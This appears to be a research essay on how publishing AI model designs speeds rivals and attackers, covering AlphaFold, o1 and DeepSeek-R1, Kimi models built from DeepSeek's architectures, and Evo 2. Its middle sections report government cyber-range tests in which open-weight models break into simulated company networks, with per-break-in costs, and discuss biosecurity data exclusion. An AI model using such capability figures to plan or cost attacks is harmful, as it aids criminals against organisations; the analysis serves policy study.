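A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research groups compete at CASP to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had worked on the problem for years, writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected such accuracy before the end of the decade.

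He also complains that DeepMind's talk on its method was "almost entirely devoid of detail". *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a researcher's account of how the model works, says the best public explanation was a single diagram in a press release until DeepMind published its paper the following July.

The talk did reveal the main ideas. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five:

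- The network reads the sequences of related proteins directly instead of statistics computed from them.
- Attention connects parts of the protein that are far apart in the chain.
- Information passes back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances within the protein.
- A further network adjusts the positions of the atoms in three dimensions and treats a rotated protein as the same protein.
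- The developers train the whole system together, so that errors in the final shape can correct every earlier step.

Outsiders did not know how DeepMind had connected these parts or exactly what error the training minimised. Baek, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tried many combinations. Their first successful network had two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, and clearly beat their earlier method. They then added a third track for positions in space and let all three exchange information throughout. In AlphaFold 2, as DeepMind had described it, the three-dimensional stage came only after the other two. The team's best system, RoseTTAFold, was therefore a new design based on the same ideas.

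RoseTTAFold was taking part in public blind tests by mid-May 2021, less than six months after the contest. The team published it on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper came out. On the contest's proteins, it scored about 80 out of 100 for how closely its predicted shapes matched the real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. These scores are approximate because Epoch AI read them off a chart for *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

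The missing details may explain part of the ten-point difference, but Baek and colleagues also mention hardware that limited the size of their models. DeepMind also ran several chips for days to make each prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one graphics card for a protein of ordinary size.

According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips. That is about 43,000 chip-hours, or $86,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of salaries and of designs Baek's team tried and rejected, but it is low enough that the price of compute alone would not have stopped a modest group.

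Most outsiders would have lacked the expertise to rebuild AlphaFold 2. Baek worked in David Baker's laboratory, which had come second to DeepMind in the contest. In an article that Portside republished, Jinbo Xu, another leading researcher in the field, told a reporter that his laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. He suspected that DeepMind had won because of its engineers and computing power. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on the kind of three-dimensional network that DeepMind used, but the computing requirements had slowed the group's progress.

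An earlier contest gives some idea of how much the details helped groups trying to copy a system. In 2018 DeepMind explained the first AlphaFold in two talks, and AlQuraishi recalls that many groups could reproduce its results right away. One of the best groups in the world needed about half a year to come close to AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 2 was a much bigger advance and probably harder to copy in any case, so DeepMind's silence explains only part of the difference.

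### o1: a secret method and an informative announcement

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the architecture, the training data or the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. But the company said in its announcement that o1 had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more of this training and with more time to think.

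DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, four months later. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. The core of the method was simple. DeepSeek gave a language model problems with answers that a program could check and rewarded it for getting them right. The model learned by itself to reason for longer and to check its work.

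DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its existing model, V3, into R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3's final training run had cost. It already had the expensive part when OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Several other companies also released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

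The four months understate how far behind DeepSeek was. Buck Shlegeris points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI had an early version of o1, known as Q*, by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. Counting from then, DeepSeek was at least 14 months behind. Some of DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning also predated o1, so the announcement probably helped it choose among ideas it was already exploring. DeepSeek may also have copied from OpenAI's models by training on their outputs.

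### Which information saved the most time

Outsiders can learn that a result is possible, what idea is behind it, and what details are needed to make it work. They learned these things in different ways for GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1.

| | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it was possible | Paper, then public demonstrations | Results of a blind contest | A product that customers could test |
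| The idea | Explained in the paper | Outlined in a talk | Mentioned in the announcement |
| Working details | Sizes and settings, but no code | Almost none for seven months | None from OpenAI |
| Time until a close match | 7 months for Gopher, 23 for OPT-175B | About 7 months | 4 months for R1 |

Outsiders took the least time to match the systems they knew least about, because they started closer to the goal in the later cases. For a reasoning model, they only had to add an extra stage of training, which took little compute, to a model they already had.

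Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, although he thinks anything from 1 to 18 months is plausible. DeepMind had started scaling up its models before GPT-3 appeared, but Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". By comparison, Cottier thinks that publishing the training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and EleutherAI about two months.

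By these estimates, learning that the approach worked helped the strong companies more than any technical detail did. The estimates are one person's judgements and have wide ranges, and Cottier can't tell how much of the six months came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement that followed. But most of that excitement came later than the paper, after people began showing online what they had done with GPT-3. OpenAI would have caused much of it by selling access to the model even if it had never described the design.

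AlQuraishi makes a similar point about proteins. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether a solution was within reach, and afterwards most of the remaining problems were engineering problems. He was referring to extensions such as proteins with unusual chemistry, but the same applies to anyone trying to copy AlphaFold 2. He also warns that engineering problems can take more work than the original discovery. Knowing that something is possible may persuade a company to start a project, but finishing it can still take a lot of engineering work.

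The value of the idea alone is the hardest to estimate, because the developers revealed it with the result or soon after. DeepMind's five ideas saved Baek's team from searching among completely different approaches, but the team still had to test many ways of combining them. OpenAI's remark about reinforcement learning may have helped its rivals more, since they already had suitable language models and tests with checkable answers.

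A published architecture usually describes a model that people can already use, so readers know what the model can do. Unless the design itself is surprising, they learn only some of the details of how it works. GPT-3's architecture was almost entirely familiar, and the new finding was that a much larger model could learn new tasks from a few examples. Shevlane reports that some researchers who worried about misuse considered the paper more dangerous than the weights because it showed everyone the benefits of scale.

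### What the 2.5-month estimate measures

Shlegeris, who writes on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much AI companies know that outsiders don't. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading company, with the usual access to its secrets, and a crystal ball showing him everything he would learn as an outsider over the next few months. He guesses the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead. The employees he has asked give a similar median answer, but he has not done a proper survey.

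Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months reflects how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not how quickly an outsider could rebuild a company's model. He therefore gives most weight to how companies train models to behave safely and how they respond to signs of trouble. He ranks architecture and algorithms last, partly because he thinks no publicly known change in architecture since the first GPT model matters for understanding whether an AI system will pursue the wrong goals. A competitor or an attacker would value the same secrets differently. MiniMax, for example, might benefit greatly from a change that halves the cost of training, even if that change didn't interest Shlegeris.

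He also regularly talks to employees of leading companies and hears rumours, some of which he thinks are leaks of important secrets. Someone without those contacts would presumably gain more from a job at one of these companies.

Shlegeris doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He acknowledges that these models were probably trained partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so their developers may be further behind in methods than the models are in scores. One commenter on his post has the impression that many trade secrets have stayed out of public research and spread mainly between the leading laboratories, but can't reconcile this with how good open-weight models are, and suggests that the secrets may not matter much.

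Shlegeris's examples of secrets that did matter are mostly about training. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it, and OpenAI had reinforcement learning for reasoning before its rivals did. He expects insiders' advantage to shrink for now, because competition pushes companies to release models sooner. It could grow again if one company pulls far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself, and 2.5 months would then cover much more progress.

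### Who succeeded

This evidence suggests that secrecy delays a capable team by months, not years. Most of the 23-month gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B was not due to secrecy. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days, so for most of the gap Meta had not yet started. In the meantime, chips became cheaper and Nvidia released better training software.

But the teams that succeeded were all unusually capable. Meta had about a thousand of the best chips available and 11 core staff. DeepSeek had already built a frontier-class language model. The BLOOM project was a large public collaboration, but it depended on €3 million of computing time from French research agencies and on engineers from the AI company Hugging Face. In late 2022 Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had copied GPT-3 on its own, although GPT-3's design had been public for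 more than two years.

Teams that fail to rebuild a model seldom publish, so the record makes rebuilding look easier than it is. Secret projects could bias the record the other way, and Cottier admits he would not know if an intelligence agency had built such a model.

The published design of GPT-3 could have been a poor guide for a group without much compute. Its developers had followed the old Kaplan rule, which made the model too large for the amount of text it learned from. Cottier calculates that under the Chinchilla rule, a model with about 15 billion parameters would match GPT-3 with a third of the training compute. By late 2022, that run would have cost about $1 million on rented chips, compared with $12 million for the original. Copying OpenAI's sizes exactly would have cost about three times as much as training the smaller model.

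## From DeepSeek's papers to Kimi's weights: how a published design can reach attackers indirectly

A group that cannot afford to build a model from a published design may still benefit if a richer company builds one and releases the weights. Moonshot has used DeepSeek's designs in three successive Kimi models and released the weights of all three. The newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, breaks into simulated company networks about as well as a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Moonshot documents in detail what it borrowed, but nobody has measured how much DeepSeek's designs contributed to the model's hacking skill.

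### What Moonshot borrowed and what it changed

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek published the architecture of its V3 model and a good deal of integration knowledge, such as how it trained the model with 8-bit numbers and kept its chips computing while they exchanged data. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

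V3's attention design, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory by storing one shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, for each earlier token instead of the token's keys and values. The model can recover both from the latent vector. *LIMINAL* (2025) explains that this recovery adds little work because the model can merge it with calculations it already performs on the query and the output.

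Seven months later, Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its new model had a similar design to V3, and listed the differences.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
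| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |

Moonshot gave K2 more experts than V3 because, in small experiments with the number of active experts fixed, a larger total gave a lower loss for the same computation. According to the curve it fitted to the results, a model that uses one expert in 32, as V3 does, needs 1.15 times as much training compute to reach the same loss as one that uses one in 48, as K2 does. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, because the extra heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but would have raised the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token input by 83%.

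The borrowed attention also caused a problem that DeepSeek's report could not have solved for Moonshot. Moonshot trained K2 with the Muon optimiser, which tended to make the scores that compare queries with keys grow out of control. In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, they passed 1,000. A common remedy rescales the keys, but MLA never writes the keys out in full when the model runs, so the remedy does not fit. Moonshot's engineers invented another. After each training step, they check the largest score *S* in each head. If it exceeds 100, they shrink that head's query and key weights so that their product falls by the factor

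*γ* = 100 ÷ *S*

K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in the loss. This fix and Z.ai's fix for the same combination are now public.

At six operations per active parameter per token, K2's main run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. DeepSeek's paper may have saved Moonshot much of the work of finding a design, but training K2 still took about as much compute as training V3.

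K3 kept MLA in 24 of its 93 layers. In K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka, Moonshot replaced it in those layers with another DeepSeek invention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), and left the 69 layers of its own Kimi Delta Attention in place. DeepSeek explained DSA in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. A small, fast component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one.
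2. The layer picks the tokens with the highest scores, up to 2,048 of them in K3.1 Pro.
3. Ordinary attention runs on those tokens alone.

On a million-token input, the compute-heavy third step therefore handles about 1/490 as many tokens as full attention would. DSA mainly saves computation, because the layer still has to keep the other tokens available in case the next query selects them.

DeepSeek made DSA easy to adopt. It built the method on top of MLA and added it to an existing model by continuing that model's training, with no other change to the architecture. It also published code to settle any details the paper left unclear. K3 already had MLA in the right layers, so Moonshot could have followed the same procedure. K3.1 Pro's weights came out eleven months after DeepSeek's paper.

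Other developers borrow in the same way. Raschka notes that GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's MLA and DSA. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model series, unrelated to Kimi K2, that uses DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design but a different form of attention. Three of the smaller models in the series take their depth, width and number of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3.

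### The route from a paper to an attacker

The indirect route has four steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker towards the end.

1. **A developer publishes a design.** DeepSeek did so for both MLA and DSA.
2. **A follower developer with enough compute uses it.** Moonshot names DeepSeek-V3 as the model for K2's architecture and lists DSA among K3.1 Pro's components.
3. **The follower releases the weights.** Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's on 4 November 2026.
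4. **An attacker downloads the weights and does harm with them.** Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, and government tests show that it can carry out attacks. But people can run it on private computers that nobody monitors, so outsiders will often be unable to tell when an attacker has used it.

Even if documents show that the second step happened, it may not have mattered. Moonshot might have built a similar model with another form of attention, perhaps a few months later or at a higher cost. The uplift to attackers is only the difference between the model they can download now and the one they could have downloaded if the paper had not been published.

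DeepSeek also released V3's weights, which reveal much of the same design, so this example is less informative about developers that keep their weights private. An attacker could have downloaded V3, so Moonshot's borrowing gave attackers only the capabilities that K2 had and DeepSeek's own models lacked.

The situation would be different if a company published an architecture but kept the weights secret, because another developer's model based on that design might then be the first of its kind that people could download. GPT-3 is a closer precedent for this case, although Meta gave its copy, OPT-175B, only to selected researchers.

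### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Defenders can prepare in the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by matching each open-weight model to the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

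AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, in two ways. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The other tests used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. On the main one, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

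The range of 4 to 7 months therefore mostly reflects a difference between short tasks and long attacks. AISI has less confidence in the network results because it used few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long project going. On short tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier, but on the main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was released.

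The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a network attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that would help only on targets where V4-Pro has some chance of success.

Epoch AI finds a similar lag in general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of benchmark results.

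### Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new test networks

AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the model with one that Anthropic released to a restricted group of users in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results for the three networks, which were new and had better defences than AISI's earlier ones.

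| Test network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company with antivirus software on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside, with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no known way in | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

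AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and the model refused none of the tasks. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. The two models were equally capable in the test, but ordinary attackers can't get that version of Mythos 5.

A successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, an attacker would pay about $140 for each break-in on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both sums are small for a criminal who can demand a ransom.

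Ten attempts are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate of about 3% to 56%, so either model could be substantially better.

The networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had planted a route through both versions of Doing Life, and none of the networks used cloud services. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI's caution that neither version necessarily shows that a model "could compromise a well-defended network".

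AISI also did not test whether K3.1 Pro can turn software flaws into working attacks. K3 was especially weak at this in July, and K3.1 Pro's success on company networks is not evidence that it has caught up.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, so AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Attackers had to wait slightly longer for the weights, which came out in November. Closed models had improved in the meantime. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten AISI's hardest network. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

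### Why open-weight developers keep up

Published designs are only one possible reason companies such as Moonshot stay within months of the leaders. These companies have also bought more compute, hired researchers and trained on the outputs of stronger models.

Compute explains much of Moonshot's own progress. The earlier estimate for K3's main run was 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much as K2's. Moonshot credits better methods, including data and training recipes, with a gain of 2.5. If the two multiply,

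effective compute of K3 ÷ effective compute of K2 ≈ 6.2 × 2.5 ≈ 15

On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about two-thirds of this increase and all the methods together for one-third. If K3 trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of the assumed 30 trillion, compute's share would be about 55%. Either way, designs borrowed from other developers can account for only part of the rest, which also includes Moonshot's own inventions and data. The calculation covers only the main training run, and Moonshot may have taught the model much of its hacking skill in post-training.

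Compute cannot fully explain how close the followers come to the leaders, because they still have much less of it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Yet K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. If methods improve threefold a year for everyone, that accounts for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Part of this may be error, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative and the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

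Distillation could account for a good part of that factor. Epoch AI's April 2026 assessment of whether companies with little compute can compete tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Much larger reductions are possible for narrow skills. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the results show both the benefit and its limits.

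| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Hard science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

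Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has more specifically accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could probably have used its outputs only in the last stages of training, which limits how much they could have contributed. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite US export controls. If so, Moonshot may have had more compute than outsiders assumed.

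The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents K3's weak results on browser flaws as support for the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. A model trained on those answers could match Claude in general programming and still be poor at exploiting flaws. The July results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the company had not trained its model on hacking. If hacking skill comes mostly from general improvements, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, training on filtered answers could still pass on some of that skill indirectly.

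Hiring can also move unpublished methods between companies, but the leading companies have the advantage in hiring. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading companies lose know-how when researchers leave, but they also gain new ideas from people they hire from universities and smaller companies.

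Epoch AI doubts that copying methods, from publications or elsewhere, can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model, and the rival would improve in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic can also read about DSA and Kimi Delta Attention as easily as Z.ai can, and copy them, so publishing a design doesn't reduce their advantage in compute.

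This argument concerns who leads, but the risk of misuse also depends on when a dangerous model becomes downloadable. Suppose a published design speeds up both leaders and followers by three months. The gap between them stays the same, so defenders with access to the best closed models get as much warning as before. But attackers get a model of any given ability three months earlier, so a stable gap doesn't show that publication is harmless.

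No study has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from architecture papers. The closest measurements cover single changes, such as the factor of 1.15 for K2's extra experts, and most come from the developers themselves. To test this directly, researchers would train two models with the same data, compute and post-training, then compare their hacking skills. One model would use the borrowed design, and the other would use the best design the follower could have produced without it. For a model of K3's size, the second main run alone would cost about $26 million at the prices assumed earlier. Even then, the researchers would have to guess what Moonshot's engineers would have invented if DeepSeek had published nothing.

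## Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3: biology models, where compute is cheaper and data matters more

Training a second Kimi K3 would cost about $26 million for the main run alone, which is too expensive for most attackers, however well they understand its design. The leading biology models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, cost far less to train. If an attacker can afford the compute, a published design could help more, and data may be the main remaining obstacle.

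AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, was trained mainly on public data, and outsiders matched it about six months after its design appeared. The design, code and weights of Evo 2, which models DNA, are public, but one kind of data was left out of its training.

### How much compute biology models use

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Epoch AI's training compute estimates, which cover only some of these models, range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed for K3, one H100 could finish the smallest of these training runs in about four minutes.

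Evo 2 is among the largest. NVIDIA, which worked on the model with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, gives its size as 40 billion parameters and its training data as 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Evo 2 is not a standard transformer, but the usual rule of thumb still gives a rough figure:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would cost about $3 million at the prices used for K3. Epoch AI's own cost figures are higher, at high millions of dollars for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used six times the 10²³ FLOP at which a former US executive order required developers to report a model.

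| Model | Learns from | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Mostly text | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Kimi K3 | Mostly text | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1/26 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/230 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | 1/830 |

Specialised models such as AlphaFold need even less compute. The largest of them use about a tenth as much as the largest protein language models, according to Epoch AI. A group with $100,000 could pay for about a ninth of xTrimoPGLM-100B's training run.

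Compute for biology models has also grown more slowly. Since 2021 or 2022, it has risen about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialised models, compared with fivefold for frontier language models. Both biology estimates have wide ranges because each is based on fewer than 20 models.

Epoch AI concludes that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for biology models and may matter even less for misuse. It thinks progress depends more on how much good data is available. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because most developers in the field do not report enough detail for others to estimate their compute.

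### AlphaFold 3: rebuilding a model from pseudocode

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of single proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. The paper included pseudocode, which sets out each step of a program for human readers but does not run on a computer. DeepMind kept the code and weights private and let outsiders use the model, with restrictions, through a website.

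Many researchers objected that they could not check the results. *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity is one of the factors the journal considers when it publishes a paper without code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She gave pseudocode as an example of an alternative that supports reproducibility. DeepMind spoke of protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that the company never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason.

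If biosecurity was a reason to hold back AlphaFold 3's code, publishing the pseudocode undermined that reason. Several groups spent the next six months rebuilding the model. DeepMind then released the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. According to Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval.

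Tamarind Bio, which sells access to biology software, lists early versions of AlphaFold 3 from Chai Discovery (Chai-1), Baidu, ByteDance (which became Protenix) and Ligo Biosciences. It considers all four either incomplete or too restricted. MIT researchers then released Boltz-1, which MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1* describes as the first fully open model to perform at AlphaFold 3's level. Tamarind Bio was already writing about Boltz-1 in November.

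In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues started by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the description published with its paper. Their main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public collection of laboratory-measured molecular structures, and they used the same cut-off date as DeepMind. They added about 270,000 structures from OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 by AlQuraishi's group.

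They also needed less compute than DeepMind:

Boltz-1: 68,000 steps × 128 examples ≈ 8.7 million

AlphaFold 3: 150,000 steps × 256 examples ≈ 38 million

Wohlwend and colleagues put the difference in computing time at about fourfold. They credit part of it to their own improvements, but as a university team they still lacked the compute to test each change on a full-sized model. Corso told Lab Manager that some resources were "absolutely essential", and the one the team had to secure was computing power for training.

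Wohlwend and colleagues report that Boltz-1 is as accurate as the best commercial models on a wide range of structures. They tested it on 593 structures published after January 2023, more than a year after the training data cut-off, so the model could not have memorised them. Tamarind Bio reaches the same conclusion indirectly, reasoning that Boltz-1 matches Chai-1 and therefore AlphaFold 3. Such a comparison could miss small differences.

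### What the pseudocode contributed

The published description gave the MIT team a nearly complete plan, but some of it seems to have been wrong. In one part of the model, the pseudocode updated the internal data *a* like this:

*a* ← Attention(*a*) + Transition(*a*)

A standard transformer adds each result to what was there before. In the published version, the old value of *a* disappears, and the second operation can't use the result of the first. Wohlwend and colleagues changed it to two steps:

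*a* ← *a* + Attention(*a*)

*a* ← *a* + Transition(*a*)

Wohlwend and colleagues also changed a formula that sets how much different errors count during training. The published version added two quantities that an established method multiplies. They suspect that some of these differences are mistakes in DeepMind's paper. Someone who copied the pseudocode would have copied any mistakes too, so the design was most useful to people who already knew enough to correct it.

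AlphaFold 2 offers a rough comparison. Baek's group had only an outline of DeepMind's ideas and took about half a year to build a model that scored about ten points lower. The MIT team had the pseudocode for AlphaFold 3, took about as long, and matched its accuracy. This suggests that the details helped with accuracy more than with speed. But the MIT team could also use AlphaFold 2's code and OpenFold's data, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the pseudocode. DeepMind's code for AlphaFold 3 probably contributed little, since it came out only shortly before Boltz-1.

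Other designs can now reach similar accuracy. In June 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, which works without the sets of related protein sequences that AlphaFold 3 uses and runs some of its layers repeatedly, as OpenMythos does. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2 compared favourably with AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1. If DeepMind had kept its design secret, outsiders might therefore have needed up to two more years to catch up, or possibly longer, because Biohub could learn from AlphaFold 3 and its copies.

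A good university group at MIT had enough compute and data to rebuild AlphaFold 3. The design was one of the few things the group lacked, so publishing it helped them more than publishing K3's design would help a group of the same size. The MIT team gained a research tool, and predicting a molecule's shape is still far from making a weapon. It would be more worrying if the design were one of the few things a group lacked to rebuild a biology model with dangerous capabilities.

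### Evo 2: an open design with missing data

Evo 2 predicts the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training data cover all domains of life, from bacteria to people, but the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals). They did the same for the first Evo model.

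BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the developers left one group of viruses out of the training data to reduce potential misuse. Controlling the data made more sense than controlling the design. The same architecture processes DNA from crops, bacteria and human cells, so hiding it would have hindered everyone who wanted to use the model for medicine or farming. It would also have been a weak safeguard, because many companies and governments can afford a training run of Evo 2's size and could have used another design. Leaving out the viruses reduces a particular ability and has little effect on most users. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, NVIDIA's Anthony Costa praises the decision to release the model's capabilities broadly, which would have been harder to defend without a restriction like this.

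*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) cites the developers' finding that the exclusion made the model worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and at related tasks. When researchers prompted it to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA, BioNews reports. ESM3, a protein model, also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

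Evo 2 used the same architecture for the organisms it modelled well and the viruses it modelled badly, so the difference must come from the data. Someone with Evo 2's design but no suitable data would still be unable to model those viruses well. However, later findings suggest that leaving data out of training is not a lasting safeguard once anyone can download a model's weights.

Few developers in biology take even this precaution. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the models that are not frontier language models. About a third of those with safeguards, or roughly six models, were trained on filtered data. By contrast, 58% of all the models in the database come with code to run them, and 46% with their training data.

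### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material from a general model

Moonshot AI tried something similar with cyberattacks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. As the company scaled up post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation that some of the skill came from security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main training run and post-training, and some from security tasks in reinforcement learning.

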